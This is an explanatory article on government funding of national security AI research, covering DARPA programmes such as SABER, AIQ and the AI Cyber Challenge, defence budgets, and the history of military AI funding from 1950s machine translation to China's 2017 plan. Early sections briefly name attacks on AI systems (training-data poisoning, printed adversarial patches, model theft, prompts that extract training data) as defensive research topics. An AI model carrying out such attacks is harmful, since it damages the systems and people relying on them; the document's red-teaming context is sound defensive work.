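# Government interest in AI for national security: why states fund the research and what it has produced

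## What national security research on AI is, and how a policy motive becomes a published paper

National security research on artificial intelligence (AI) is research that governments fund because they expect AI to affect their armed forces, their intelligence services or the safety of systems their countries depend on. The United States has funded such work since the 1950s and has the longest and best documented record. China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and other NATO members fund it too. The main American funder is the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. Its best-known research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), pays outside teams to attempt high-risk projects. University researchers publish much of the resulting work in ordinary journals and conferences, on subjects that seem to have little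 to do with war.

The research has three broad aims. The first is defending against threats that AI creates or worsens, such as deepfakes, automated hacking, hostile drones and attacks on a state's own AI systems. The second is using AI to give soldiers, intelligence analysts or cyber defenders new abilities. The third is understanding how AI systems work, when they fail and what they can do.

DARPA has a current or recent project on defending AI systems and another on using them. The first, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (SABER), is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weak points. Academic researchers have shown, mostly in simulations or controlled tests, that an attacker can corrupt a system's training data, fool its vision with a specially printed patch, or steal a model. DARPA acknowledges that the risks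 to AI on a real battlefield "remain largely unknown". The second project is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that DARPA announced in August 2023. According to GovCon Wire's *Diving Into 3 Key DARPA AI Programs*, it aimed to produce AI tools that protect the software behind critical infrastructure.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) is an example of research aimed at understanding AI. It tests whether mathematics can guarantee in advance what an AI system will and will not be able to do. Evaluators now mostly give AI systems questions like those they would give a person. DARPA objects that a good score on one set of questions does not guarantee the same answers after a simple rewording, let alone in the field.

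The aims overlap, often within a single project. AIQ studies how models generalise, but DARPA wants the answer so that the military can use AI with confidence, and one of the problems it cites is that simple prompts can make a model disclose its training data, which is a defence problem. A $1.8 million DARPA award to a team at the University of Maryland and New York University has a similar mix of aims. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, the researchers will study what drives generalisation, try to improve performance in changing environments, and protect language models from manipulation. Anyone who counts projects by aim therefore has to choose a main aim for each, and careful people will sometimes choose differently. They may also use different lists of aims. Buchanan's *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity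 and Artificial Intelligence* divides the subject into offence, defence, adversarial learning (the weaknesses of machine-learning systems themselves) and overarching questions, with no separate heading for understanding AI.

### Why officials say they pay, and what else might explain it

Officials give several reasons for funding this research, and the plainest is to gain an advantage over a rival, usually China. In a 2026 call for proposals, DARPA invited ideas that promise "decisive information or computational advantage for the United States and its allies". Marge (2026), a DARPA programme manager, told a research audience that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had arrived only a few months behind its American competitors and that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was coming close to them.

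Fear of surprise is a related motive. DARPA describes its mission as making early investments that "create or prevent technological surprise", and it scores proposals partly on how well they serve that mission. A third motive is concern about what others may do with AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers approach industry for artificial intelligence (AI), secure computing, and cyber* reported a DARPA call, open until November 2025, that sought defences against adversaries with advanced AI. Its four themes were trustworthy AI, resilient systems, cyber operations and countering information warfare, so even a call with a defensive rationale covered all three aims.

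Officials also doubt the security of their own AI systems. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to check the AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities.

The last argument is that companies will not do enough of this work on their own. *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages* (Whitehair and Johnson, 2026) restates the general economic argument that knowledge spreads easily, so a firm that pays for a discovery captures only part of the benefit and invests less than society would want. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a workshop of industry, academic and government specialists, adds a problem specific to AI security. A programmer can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, but fixing one in an AI model may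 require expensive retraining that makes the model worse at its normal job, so developers may leave a system online with flaws they know about. The workshop recommended that public AI research give security more weight. The argument is less persuasive for research on understanding AI, which companies do fund. IBM, for example, funded *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (2024), which addresses a question close to AIQ's.

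Funders give these reasons in documents that have to win approval, and other explanations fit much of the same spending. One is that budgets follow technical progress. A 2026 DARPA call on AI for scientific discovery opens by claiming that AI agents can now write good code, and links to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 as support. DARPA's *Future Program* (2025) notice for SABER cites four research papers, the oldest from 2014. In both cases the agency was reacting to something researchers or companies had already done. This does not refute the official account, since a new capability in anyone's hands is also a new threat, and dates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

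Another explanation is that agencies want larger budgets and a threat helps them ask for more money. Basic research fits this explanation poorly. Whitehair and Johnson compared the Defense Department's requests for basic research with what it received in budgets since 2010, and found that Congress frequently gave more than the department had requested. An agency seeking a larger budget would have requested that money itself, though it might deliberately ask for too little if it expected Congress to make up the difference.

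The sharpest criticism is that the threats are exaggerated. MINT Lab's literature review, *AI in War and by the Military*, highlights a 2025 argument by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that the American race with China towards human-level AI is largely a story told in the West, which may come true because people act on it. He says Chinese public statements dwell more on economic modernisation. Marge's list of Chinese models partly answers him by showing that the competitors are close in capability, but this does not show that a government is racing, or what it is racing for. The evidence on attacks against military AI is thinner still, since DARPA itself wrote that nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings. That could mean that the danger is small or that nobody has looked properly, and a red team is a reasonable way to find out.

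### Who pays, and by what means

The Defense Department accounted for half of all federal research and development money in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research mostly support basic research at universities. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays others to do its research. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) has a similar role for the intelligence services.

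Civilian agencies also contribute. The National Science Foundation funds a great deal of AI research, some of it on security. NITRD, the federal computing-research programme, reports AI spending by agency, including funding for a network of National AI Research Institutes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets measurement standards, is a partner in AIQ. Since 2023, several governments have also created their own institutes that test advanced AI models.

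The form of payment affects what researchers owe in return. A grant supports a project that the researchers have largely designed, and they normally publish the results. Under a cooperative agreement, the funder takes an active part in the project. A contract buys specified work, often software or a report. An "other transaction" is a more flexible agreement, outside the usual purchasing rules, that the Defense Department often uses for prototypes. A prize, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, pays for a result and leaves the method to the contestants. Agencies can also publish a shared test and let anyone try it. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes how the Air Force's AI Accelerator does this with its public challenges. People who work on such a challenge may receive no military money, so their papers may not acknowledge a military funder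 even though the military chose the problem.

### From a threat to a paper

DARPA's AIQ program can be followed from start to finish in public documents. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), begins with the problem that the military wants to work alongside AI, but no method exists to guarantee what an AI system can do. DARPA tied this problem to the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting data and AI and to the 2022 National Defense Strategy.

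A strategy that calls AI essential can justify buying AI as easily as studying it, and buying costs more. For fiscal year 2027 the department requested $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the procurement request includes $4.2 billion for the military's own AI infrastructure. That is almost twice the department's request for basic research in all subjects.

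Even inside the research budget, little of the money goes to the kind of work that ends in a journal. The department sorts the budget into eight activities, numbered 6.1 to 6.8:

- 6.1, basic research, seeks knowledge without a specific product in mind.
- 6.2, applied research, works towards a stated military need.
- 6.3, advanced technology development, carries promising ideas further, and together with 6.1 and 6.2 makes up what the department calls science and technology.
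- 6.4 to 6.8 cover prototypes, full development, management, upgrades to systems already in service and a software pilot.

Science and technology took 13% of the defense research budget in fiscal year 2025, while upgrades to existing systems (budget category 6.7) took 37%. *Department of Defense research, development, test, and evaluation categorization*, from the federal science statistics office NCSES, does not count 6.7 as research and development. For the 2027 request, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $2.1 billion for basic research and $6.1 billion for applied research, together about 2.4% of the total.

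A research topic can also change its name in the budget. In its 2026 request, DARPA moved basic research from older lines into a new one, "Emerging Opportunities", at $360.5 million. The title doesn't mention AI, but HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a commercial summary of the budget documents, lists AI assurance among the line's subjects. The Army had three research lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles, worth $68 million in total in 2026, and its 2027 request contains no money for any of them. The Army may have stopped the work or moved it under another heading, and a count of budget titles would show a fall to zero in either case.

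Once it had funding, DARPA issued the AIQ solicitation in June 2024. The solicitation asked one set of teams for mathematical results and another for large-scale tests of those results. One target was a method that could predict a model's test score to within 5% on specific problems. DARPA expected the work to be unclassified and planned no limits on publication for "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. But DARPA decides which projects count as fundamental, and teams whose projects don't qualify have to accept restrictions. Other programmes are classified, and the 2027 research request includes $58.7 billion for them, about seven times the amount for basic and applied research combined.

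In the awards of May 2025, SRI International, a research institute in California, received $1,768,725, according to SAM Daily (2025). The software company Kitware won a three-year contract worth up to $3,715,656, in a competition that drew 13 bids, according to HigherGov. Firms can publish, and Kitware's work under the contract led to a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But DARPA mainly bought an evaluation toolkit from Kitware, as the company's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) shows. Larger sums go to firms for products. In July 2025 the department signed a $200 million prototype agreement with AIQ Phase, a San Francisco company, as EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reported. The company has no connection to DARPA's AIQ programme, but a careless search for "AIQ" would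 include its agreement, which is far larger than the programme's actual awards.

The resulting paper, *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026), appeared in May 2026, nearly two years after the call. It examines how to learn about an AI model when one can only ask it questions. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of a small language model, half of them on material that included politics and government, and then tried to tell the two groups apart from their answers. Questions about politics worked best, though unrelated questions still did better than chance on average.

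Their theorem shows how many questions an investigator needs. Suppose the groups differ in *r* ways, and a randomly chosen question has probability ρ of revealing nothing about a given difference. After *m* questions, the probability that no classifier can do better than chance is at most the sum of the *r* terms ρ^*m*, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labelled models grows. If there is one difference and half of all questions miss it, ten questions reduce that sum to about one in a thousand. This matches DARPA's request for a mathematical result supported by an experiment, though the abstract refers only to "auditing tasks" and does not mention the military.

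The sequence of threat, strategy, budget, call, award and paper is a fair description of how the money moves, but researchers' ideas also influence what agencies fund. In its 2024 solicitation, DARPA listed mathematical tools that looked promising. Its source for one of them was a 2023 personal communication from Carey Priebe, the Johns Hopkins statistician who is the third author of the 2026 paper. A researcher's suggestion thus helped to shape the call that later paid for the research. Agencies also seek such advice openly. In June 2026, DARPA used its *AI Forge Program* (2026) notice to ask universities what AI research they were able to do.

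### What the chain leaves behind

Nobody keeps a list of all national security research on AI, so people who want to measure it rely on award records and funding acknowledgements. Award records give the recipient, date and amount, but they seldom show which papers resulted. Funding acknowledgements, where authors name their funders, help link papers to that funding. Helm and colleagues give an AIQ award number. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026) name DARPA, the Army Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office in *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI*.

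A paper's acknowledgements are the best single evidence of who funded it, but they do not show how much each funder contributed. *Qumus* (2026), which describes an AI system that runs experiments on quantum materials, acknowledges the National Science Foundation, the Air Force, the Army, a private foundation and Japanese agencies. It could count as a military paper, a civilian one or a fraction of each, and the choice changes the totals. Some military research also yields no paper. Whitehair and Johnson doubt that the Pentagon's applied research produced many open publications, given the security controls on its technical data.

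Author affiliations help identify research that government staff do themselves. The workshop report by Musser and colleagues has authors from the federal cybersecurity agency and the Pentagon's AI office, which a grant number would not show. Affiliations reveal little about who funds university authors, because their employer is the same whoever pays.

The remaining method is a topic search, which looks for words such as "adversarial" or "military" in titles and abstracts. Topic searches are easy to run and cover every country, including those that publish no award data, but they miss many papers. *El Agente Forjador* (2026) is about software agents for quantum simulation, and no sensible list of security keywords would find it, although DARPA helped fund it alongside Canadian public funds and private philanthropy. Topic searches can also return papers that the government didn't fund, as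 a search built around AIQ's subject would with the IBM-funded paper.

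## 1950s to 2013: the military as the first patron of AI research

American security agencies began paying for what later became AI research because they wanted to translate Russian texts. After the Second World War the Soviet Union replaced Germany as the enemy, and officials worried about how little they knew about it. The new electronic computers seemed to offer a quick way to translate Soviet scientific papers. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes a 1952 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where a Defense Department official thought his department, and probably other agencies, would fund such work.

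One of the guests was Leon Dostert, a Georgetown University linguist who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He arrived sceptical of machine translation but left wanting to build a small working system. He and IBM held a demonstration in New York on 7 January 1954, in which an operator who knew no Russian entered more than sixty Russian sentences and the machine printed English translations.

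The program had a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, and six rules that used code numbers attached to the dictionary entries. For example, Russian puts the words of "major general" in the opposite order, so the entry for the second Russian word carried the code 110. When the program read 110, it looked back for the code 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin had chosen the sentences and built the dictionary to fit them, so the result did not show how well the program would translate other text. Dostert still forecast that automatic translation in important fields might be a fact in "five, perhaps three, years".

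The government then funded research on machine translation. In October 1963 the National Science Foundation (NSF), acting also for the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on the research. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts total funding at $19.8 million over about a decade, with $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC* that American research on machine translation received only about $12 million to $13 million, because much of the Air Force's share probably bought computer equipment. The agencies also passed money to one another. The NSF's $411,600 in grants to Georgetown included $305,000 from the CIA,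 so the research would have looked civilian to anyone who went by the grant numbers.

ALPAC found almost no shortage of translators to justify the spending. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Computer output still needed human correction. At the Air Force's translation unit, a corrected machine translation cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 from a contractor, and took an average of 109 days to deliver. In a test with physics papers, people reading uncorrected machine output scored 29% lower on comprehension and were 21% slower than people reading human translations.

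ALPAC held that an agency could justify paying for this research if the subject was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or if the work promised early savings or met an operational need. The agencies had funded machine translation mostly for the second, practical reason, so ALPAC judged it by that standard and found that it fell short. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, separately recommended that the NSF spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science.

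Hutchins holds that ALPAC ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Funding ended gradually, with Georgetown receiving nothing after 1963 and a project at the University of Texas lasting until 1975. He also thinks the committee was unfair in places. It considered only American officials' and scientists' need for translations from Russian, and it compared general-purpose systems, some of them prototypes, with the sentences translated in the 1954 demonstration. But he agrees that the translations and the return on the money were poor.

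### ARPA and its laboratories

The rest of AI faced no such reckoning in the 1960s. A $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, funded the field's founding event, a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Military money arrived at almost the same time. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J.C. Shaw that proved theorems in logic. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. A military-funded laboratory supplied these in return for help supervising its graduate students.

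Military funding for AI research expanded in 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened its Information Processing Techniques Office. The office's first head, J.C.R. Licklider, argued that AI was central to the agency's mission because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow and direct their forces. This gave ARPA a military rationale broad enough to cover work on problem solving, language, pattern recognition, graphics and theorem proving.

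ARPA's way of funding research also meant that it set few conditions. It built up a few institutions, first MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University), then Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Much of its AI funding came through larger projects. Project MAC at MIT, which was mainly meant to let many people share one computer, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. For the first ten to fifteen years, McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their research as essentially free of immediate applications.

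Funders and researchers could see the same project differently. SRI's AI centre, founded in 1966, set out to develop automatons that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment". It built Shakey, a robot that needed basic research on planning, language and vision, and the methods remained in use after the robot itself. *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, which Pyati wrote for an association of American research universities, argues that the ideas behind today's military AI came from curiosity-driven research with no clear military use in mind. This is a fair account of how many researchers saw their work, but it leaves out the funder's view, since Licklider had a military use in mind from the start.

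### The Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report

In 1969, as the Vietnam War made military money unpopular on campuses, Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation" (*Public Law 91-121*, Section 203). The provision became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after the Senate majority leader, although The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) credited it to Senator Fulbright. The newspaper predicted that most of Harvard's defence grants would survive it.

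Mansfield asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out what happened. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* shows that the Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 had a total of $8.8 million in fiscal year 1970 funding, about 2% of the research budget. The total loss was larger because most projects ran for years on annual instalments.

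The Defense Department had given its reviewers no criteria, and they disagreed widely. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of the 28 projects with 1970 funding that its field offices had rejected. The Navy's first reviewers disqualified five of 200 general physics projects, and its final reviewers disqualified 47. The Navy also dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors do not serve long enough to benefit.

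ARPA did not disqualify any projects. GAO thought ARPA interpreted the law more broadly than the military services did, and questioned several of its behavioural science projects. One was a $9.6 million effort to develop computer tools for such research, which seemed to the auditors to be the NSF's responsibility.

ARPA's money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell after the Mansfield Amendment, which complicates the common story that the amendment ended the free years of AI. The National Research Council does list the amendment among the causes, and reports that ARPA's managers now had to justify AI by its immediate use to the military. Demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. An internal change added to the pressure in 1969, the same year as the amendment, when Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office and gave AI its own budget line, which officials then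 had to defend to the Pentagon and Congress. The timing makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate, but the GAO figures suggest that the amendment affected ARPA mainly by making its managers careful.

Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the department was applying the test more widely than Congress had written it, even to money left over from earlier years. A few months before, Physics Today had noted that university physicists who called their work militarily relevant to keep a grant might have to defend it to militant students. The House voted in May 1970 to drop the restriction, and notes in the *2016 US Code* show a later version that required only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

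Britain cut its AI research because of doubts about the science, not its military relevance. The Science Research Council, a civilian body, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey the field, and in 1973 he delivered a very sceptical report. Lighthill credited AI's successes to modelling in established disciplines, and he was hardest on robotics. He also argued that methods that worked on small problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. Lighthill had no expertise in AI, and researchers resented his verdict, but a large fall in British AI research followed, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*.

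The report was also read in Washington. A Defense Department panel that included leading AI researchers assessed ARPA's own AI programme and raised some of the same doubts. ARPA then moved money out of robotics and into work with a defined mission, which hurt SRI badly.

### Speech Understanding Research

Speech research was the first big test of the new demand for results. In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and committed $3 million a year for five years. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, cut this to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. The system was to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences.

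Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest. Its builders compiled every sentence that a small artificial grammar allowed into one network of about 15,000 states, each representing a possible sound. HARPY looked for the path that best matched the recording, dropping unpromising paths as it went. In 1976 it handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words from five speakers and got about 5% of the sentences wrong, which nominally beat the target.

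DARPA nevertheless ended the programme without the five-year sequel that Roberts had planned. According to the National Research Council, nobody had settled the details of the final test at the outset, and people disagreed over how the teams had run it. The grammar mattered greatly because a grammar that allows only a few words at each point leaves a program little to choose between, so a good score on a narrow task shows little about ordinary speech. Some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had missed its goals.

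They were probably right about the systems but too pessimistic about the research. DRAGON, a predecessor of HARPY that James Baker built at Carnegie Mellon, relied on statistics, while most rival systems relied on rules about language and context. Roughly, such a system looks for the word sequence *W* that makes P(sounds | *W*) × P(*W*) as large as possible. The first term measures how well the words fit the recording, and the second how likely people are to say those words in that order. Baker and his wife Janet took the approach to IBM, where decoding one sentence took about an hour on a large computer, and later founded Dragon Systems. In 1997 the company sold a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary. DARPA helped pay for the work at the beginning and the end, but IBM funded it in the years between, and many of the ideas came from statisticians who did not think of themselves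 as AI researchers.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in 1983, when it committed $1 billion over ten years to the Strategic Computing Initiative. The main argument this time was foreign competition. Japan had begun its Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build computers suited to AI, and many Americans feared losing the computer industry as they were losing consumer electronics. The Pentagon also wanted better technology to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers over NATO in Europe. Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey Programme, which restored some of the support lost after the Lighthill report.

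Strategic Computing planned a demonstration for each service. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" to advise a fighter pilot, the Army a land vehicle that drove itself, and the Navy a system to help manage a battle. DARPA hoped these would make the services want AI and force the underlying research forward. About 60% of the money went to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors in software and AI were established defence firms.

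The effect on federal spending was large. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the National Research Council and include Strategic Computing.

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research in AI | 44.1 | 86 |
| Applied research in AI | 61.5 | 188 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |
| Defense Department's share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| Defense Department's share of applied research | 92% | 95% |

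The Defense Department paid for about 84% of all federal AI research in both years, but funding for applied research grew faster than funding for basic research. The council warns that the labels "basic" and "applied" are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence, but researchers still noticed the change in DARPA's style.

The demonstrations disappointed. In 1985 the Army's vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. It later improved, but never came close to being usable by soldiers. Contractors struggled to meet the public milestones, partly because the AI fell short and partly because it was hard to fit into larger systems. The programme had also attracted private investors to expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, and to the expensive computers built to run them. Cheaper workstations eliminated the market for those computers within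 a few years.

According to Pyati, the military did use a planning tool from the same period, DARPA's Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to plan logistics and the transport of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. The tool was less ambitious than the three original demonstrations and was used for work that staff officers already did by hand.

According to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of the main history of Strategic Computing, the programme went through at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme and slowly disappeared after about 1990 into a wider government effort on supercomputers and networks. The reviewer still thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, but granted that nobody can know what a steadier course would have produced.

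DARPA commissioned the history *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), which describes long disputes over whether the agency could approve the text. A new office director then wanted to cancel the contract, reasoning that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. DARPA eventually withdrew its support, and Roland finished the book without it. The two historians saw more of the agency's records than an outsider could have, though never all they asked for, and they found no sign of a cover-up.

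### The shared test

The quarrel over HARPY had a lasting result. When DARPA went back to funding speech recognition in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how they would measure success. By the late 1980s this had become a regular method, which worked as follows:

1. DARPA chooses one task for everybody and fixes the way of scoring it.
2. All the teams receive the same data for building their systems.
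3. A neutral body keeps back a test set that no team has seen. For speech this was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
4. On a set date, each team runs its system on the hidden test and sends in the output.
5. The neutral body scores every entry in the same way and publishes the results, and the teams meet to compare methods.

An early task was Resource Management, in which people read out queries about Navy ships with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The score was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "show all ships in the gulf" and the system prints "show ships in a gulf", it has missed one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is two in six, or 33%. Hiding the test sentences kept teams from tuning their systems to them.

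ALPAC had complained in 1966 that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, and DARPA's shared tests partly solved that problem. They also gave DARPA influence over groups it did not fund, such as AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, which all joined the annual speech tests. The best techniques spread quickly to every participant and from there into products. The National Research Council was concerned that a field in which everyone copies the winner may try fewer approaches. Critics took the tests as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research than it once had.

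For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers of different ages and specialities about this history. The interviewees connected the rise of numerical benchmarks with the spread of statistical methods in the 1990s, and described changes in the culture around benchmarks as one of the large shifts in the field. The interviews are good evidence of how researchers experienced the change, but weaker evidence that DARPA caused it, because faster computers and large collections of digital text arrived in the same years and favoured the same methods.

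### After September 2001

DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic research on AI, fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave officials new reasons to spend. Intelligence agencies had far more foreign speech and text than their linguists could process. Officials had once believed the same of Russian, but the important languages were now Arabic and Chinese. DARPA's Global Autonomous Language Exploitation programme, which began in 2005, paid large teams to transcribe and translate both. Its main measure of progress was the number of changes a human editor had to make before the machine's version meant the same as a good translation, whereas ALPAC had treated the need for human correction as proof of failure.

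Total Information Awareness, a DARPA surveillance programme that began in 2002, aimed to search travel, financial and other records for patterns that might reveal a planned attack. Congress stopped its funding in 2003 after an outcry over privacy.

Other research tried to predict what an enemy would do. In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, Kott and Ownby (2015) write that the security posture after the attacks drove investment in this area. Kott worked at DARPA, which started a programme called RAID in 2004 to anticipate enemy actions during an operation. The paper also describes an earlier planning tool, CADET, which turned a commander's outline into a detailed battle plan. For each friendly move, CADET's rules proposed a likely enemy reaction and a counter to it.

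Nine officers graded CADET's plans and human ones without knowing which was which. CADET averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human planners 4.4. A plan took about 0.4 hours of a person's time with CADET and 16 without it. The time saved is impressive, but the grades are less so, because the instructions defined 5 as typical Army quality and neither group reached it. CADET also could not reason about deception, which is much of what a real enemy does. The word "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to human opponents, not attacks on machine-learning systems.

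The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the intelligence services their own funder for high-risk research when it set up IARPA in 2006–07. *Technical Research Innovations of the US National Security System* (Maciel, Bayerl and Kerr Pinheiro, 2019) lists IARPA among several agencies that the government modelled on DARPA after the September 11 attacks. The study, which covered papers published between 2009 and 2017, found that intelligence funding concentrated on quantum science, social forecasting, computer cognition and signal processing, so AI was one interest among several.

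The best-known programme of the 2000s was a set of races in which DARPA offered prizes for cars that could drive themselves. Congress had set a goal in 2000 that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. In the first race, across the Mojave Desert in 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles of a 142-mile course, and DARPA did not award the $1 million prize. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year, and Stanford's won $2 million. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon won a harder contest among moving traffic in a mock town. The Army fell far short of its goal for 2015, but engineers from the winning teams went on to lead the commercial development of driverless cars.

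From the Georgetown demonstration to the desert races, officials funded AI research mainly so they could use AI. The work they funded to understand AI was mostly testing, which they wanted in order to choose between systems. None of these programmes was mainly meant to defend against AI, and the federal tables for the 1980s have no line for that purpose. Spending on it was probably very small, because hostile states and criminals had little AI to defend against.

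## 2014 to 2021: rivalry with China and the drive to use AI

In 2012 a neural network built by three researchers at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising photographs. Entrants could make five guesses per picture, and all five of the Toronto network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The method, deep learning, passes an image through many layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the outputs match the labels people have given to example images. Companies took up the method quickly and hired many of the leading researchers. The Defense Department had paid for most federal AI research in the 1980s, but by the mid-2010s it was late to adopt the field's most important technique.

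The department also feared losing its technical lead over other armed forces. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an effort that officials came to call the Third Offset. The United States had offset the Soviet Union's larger forces with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. China and Russia now had precision weapons too. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, thought AI and autonomous machines offered the best chance of a new lead, mostly by helping people decide and fight faster.

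Allen (2017), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explained why a lead in AI would be harder for the United States to keep than its lead in stealth and precision weapons. The Defense Department and its contractors had developed those technologies themselves, which gave the country a monopoly for nearly four decades. But the best AI research came from companies and universities that put much of it online, where rivals could use it too.

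In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, which is the problem Lighthill had raised about AI in general in 1973. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge who was ahead, so it searched only a small part of the possibilities. Chinese military writers discussed what the result might mean for command in war, and sixteen months after the match China had a national AI plan. The match probably hurried the plan along, but it was not the only cause, since the planners also cited an earlier Chinese AI programme and the strategies of other developed countries.

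### China's 2017 plan and military-civil fusion

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The sums are targets for the size of the industry, not promises of state spending.

| By | Standing in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
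| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

By official figures, China's AI industry exceeded 700 billion yuan in 2024, well past the 2025 target, though officials have some freedom in deciding what counts as AI. The scientific targets are harder to check. The planners admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, though it ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents.

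Military use is one of the six main tasks in the State Council's AI plan and takes up a single paragraph. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war simulation and defence equipment, and wanted civilian scientists to join major defence projects. Much more of the plan concerns factories, hospitals, courts and cities. The planners also wanted to use AI for security at home. They expected it to detect changes in the public's mood early, and thought it would be irreplaceable in keeping society stable. American defence budgets have no equivalent aim. The plan's research lists also include algorithms that people can interpret and tools for testing the security of AI.

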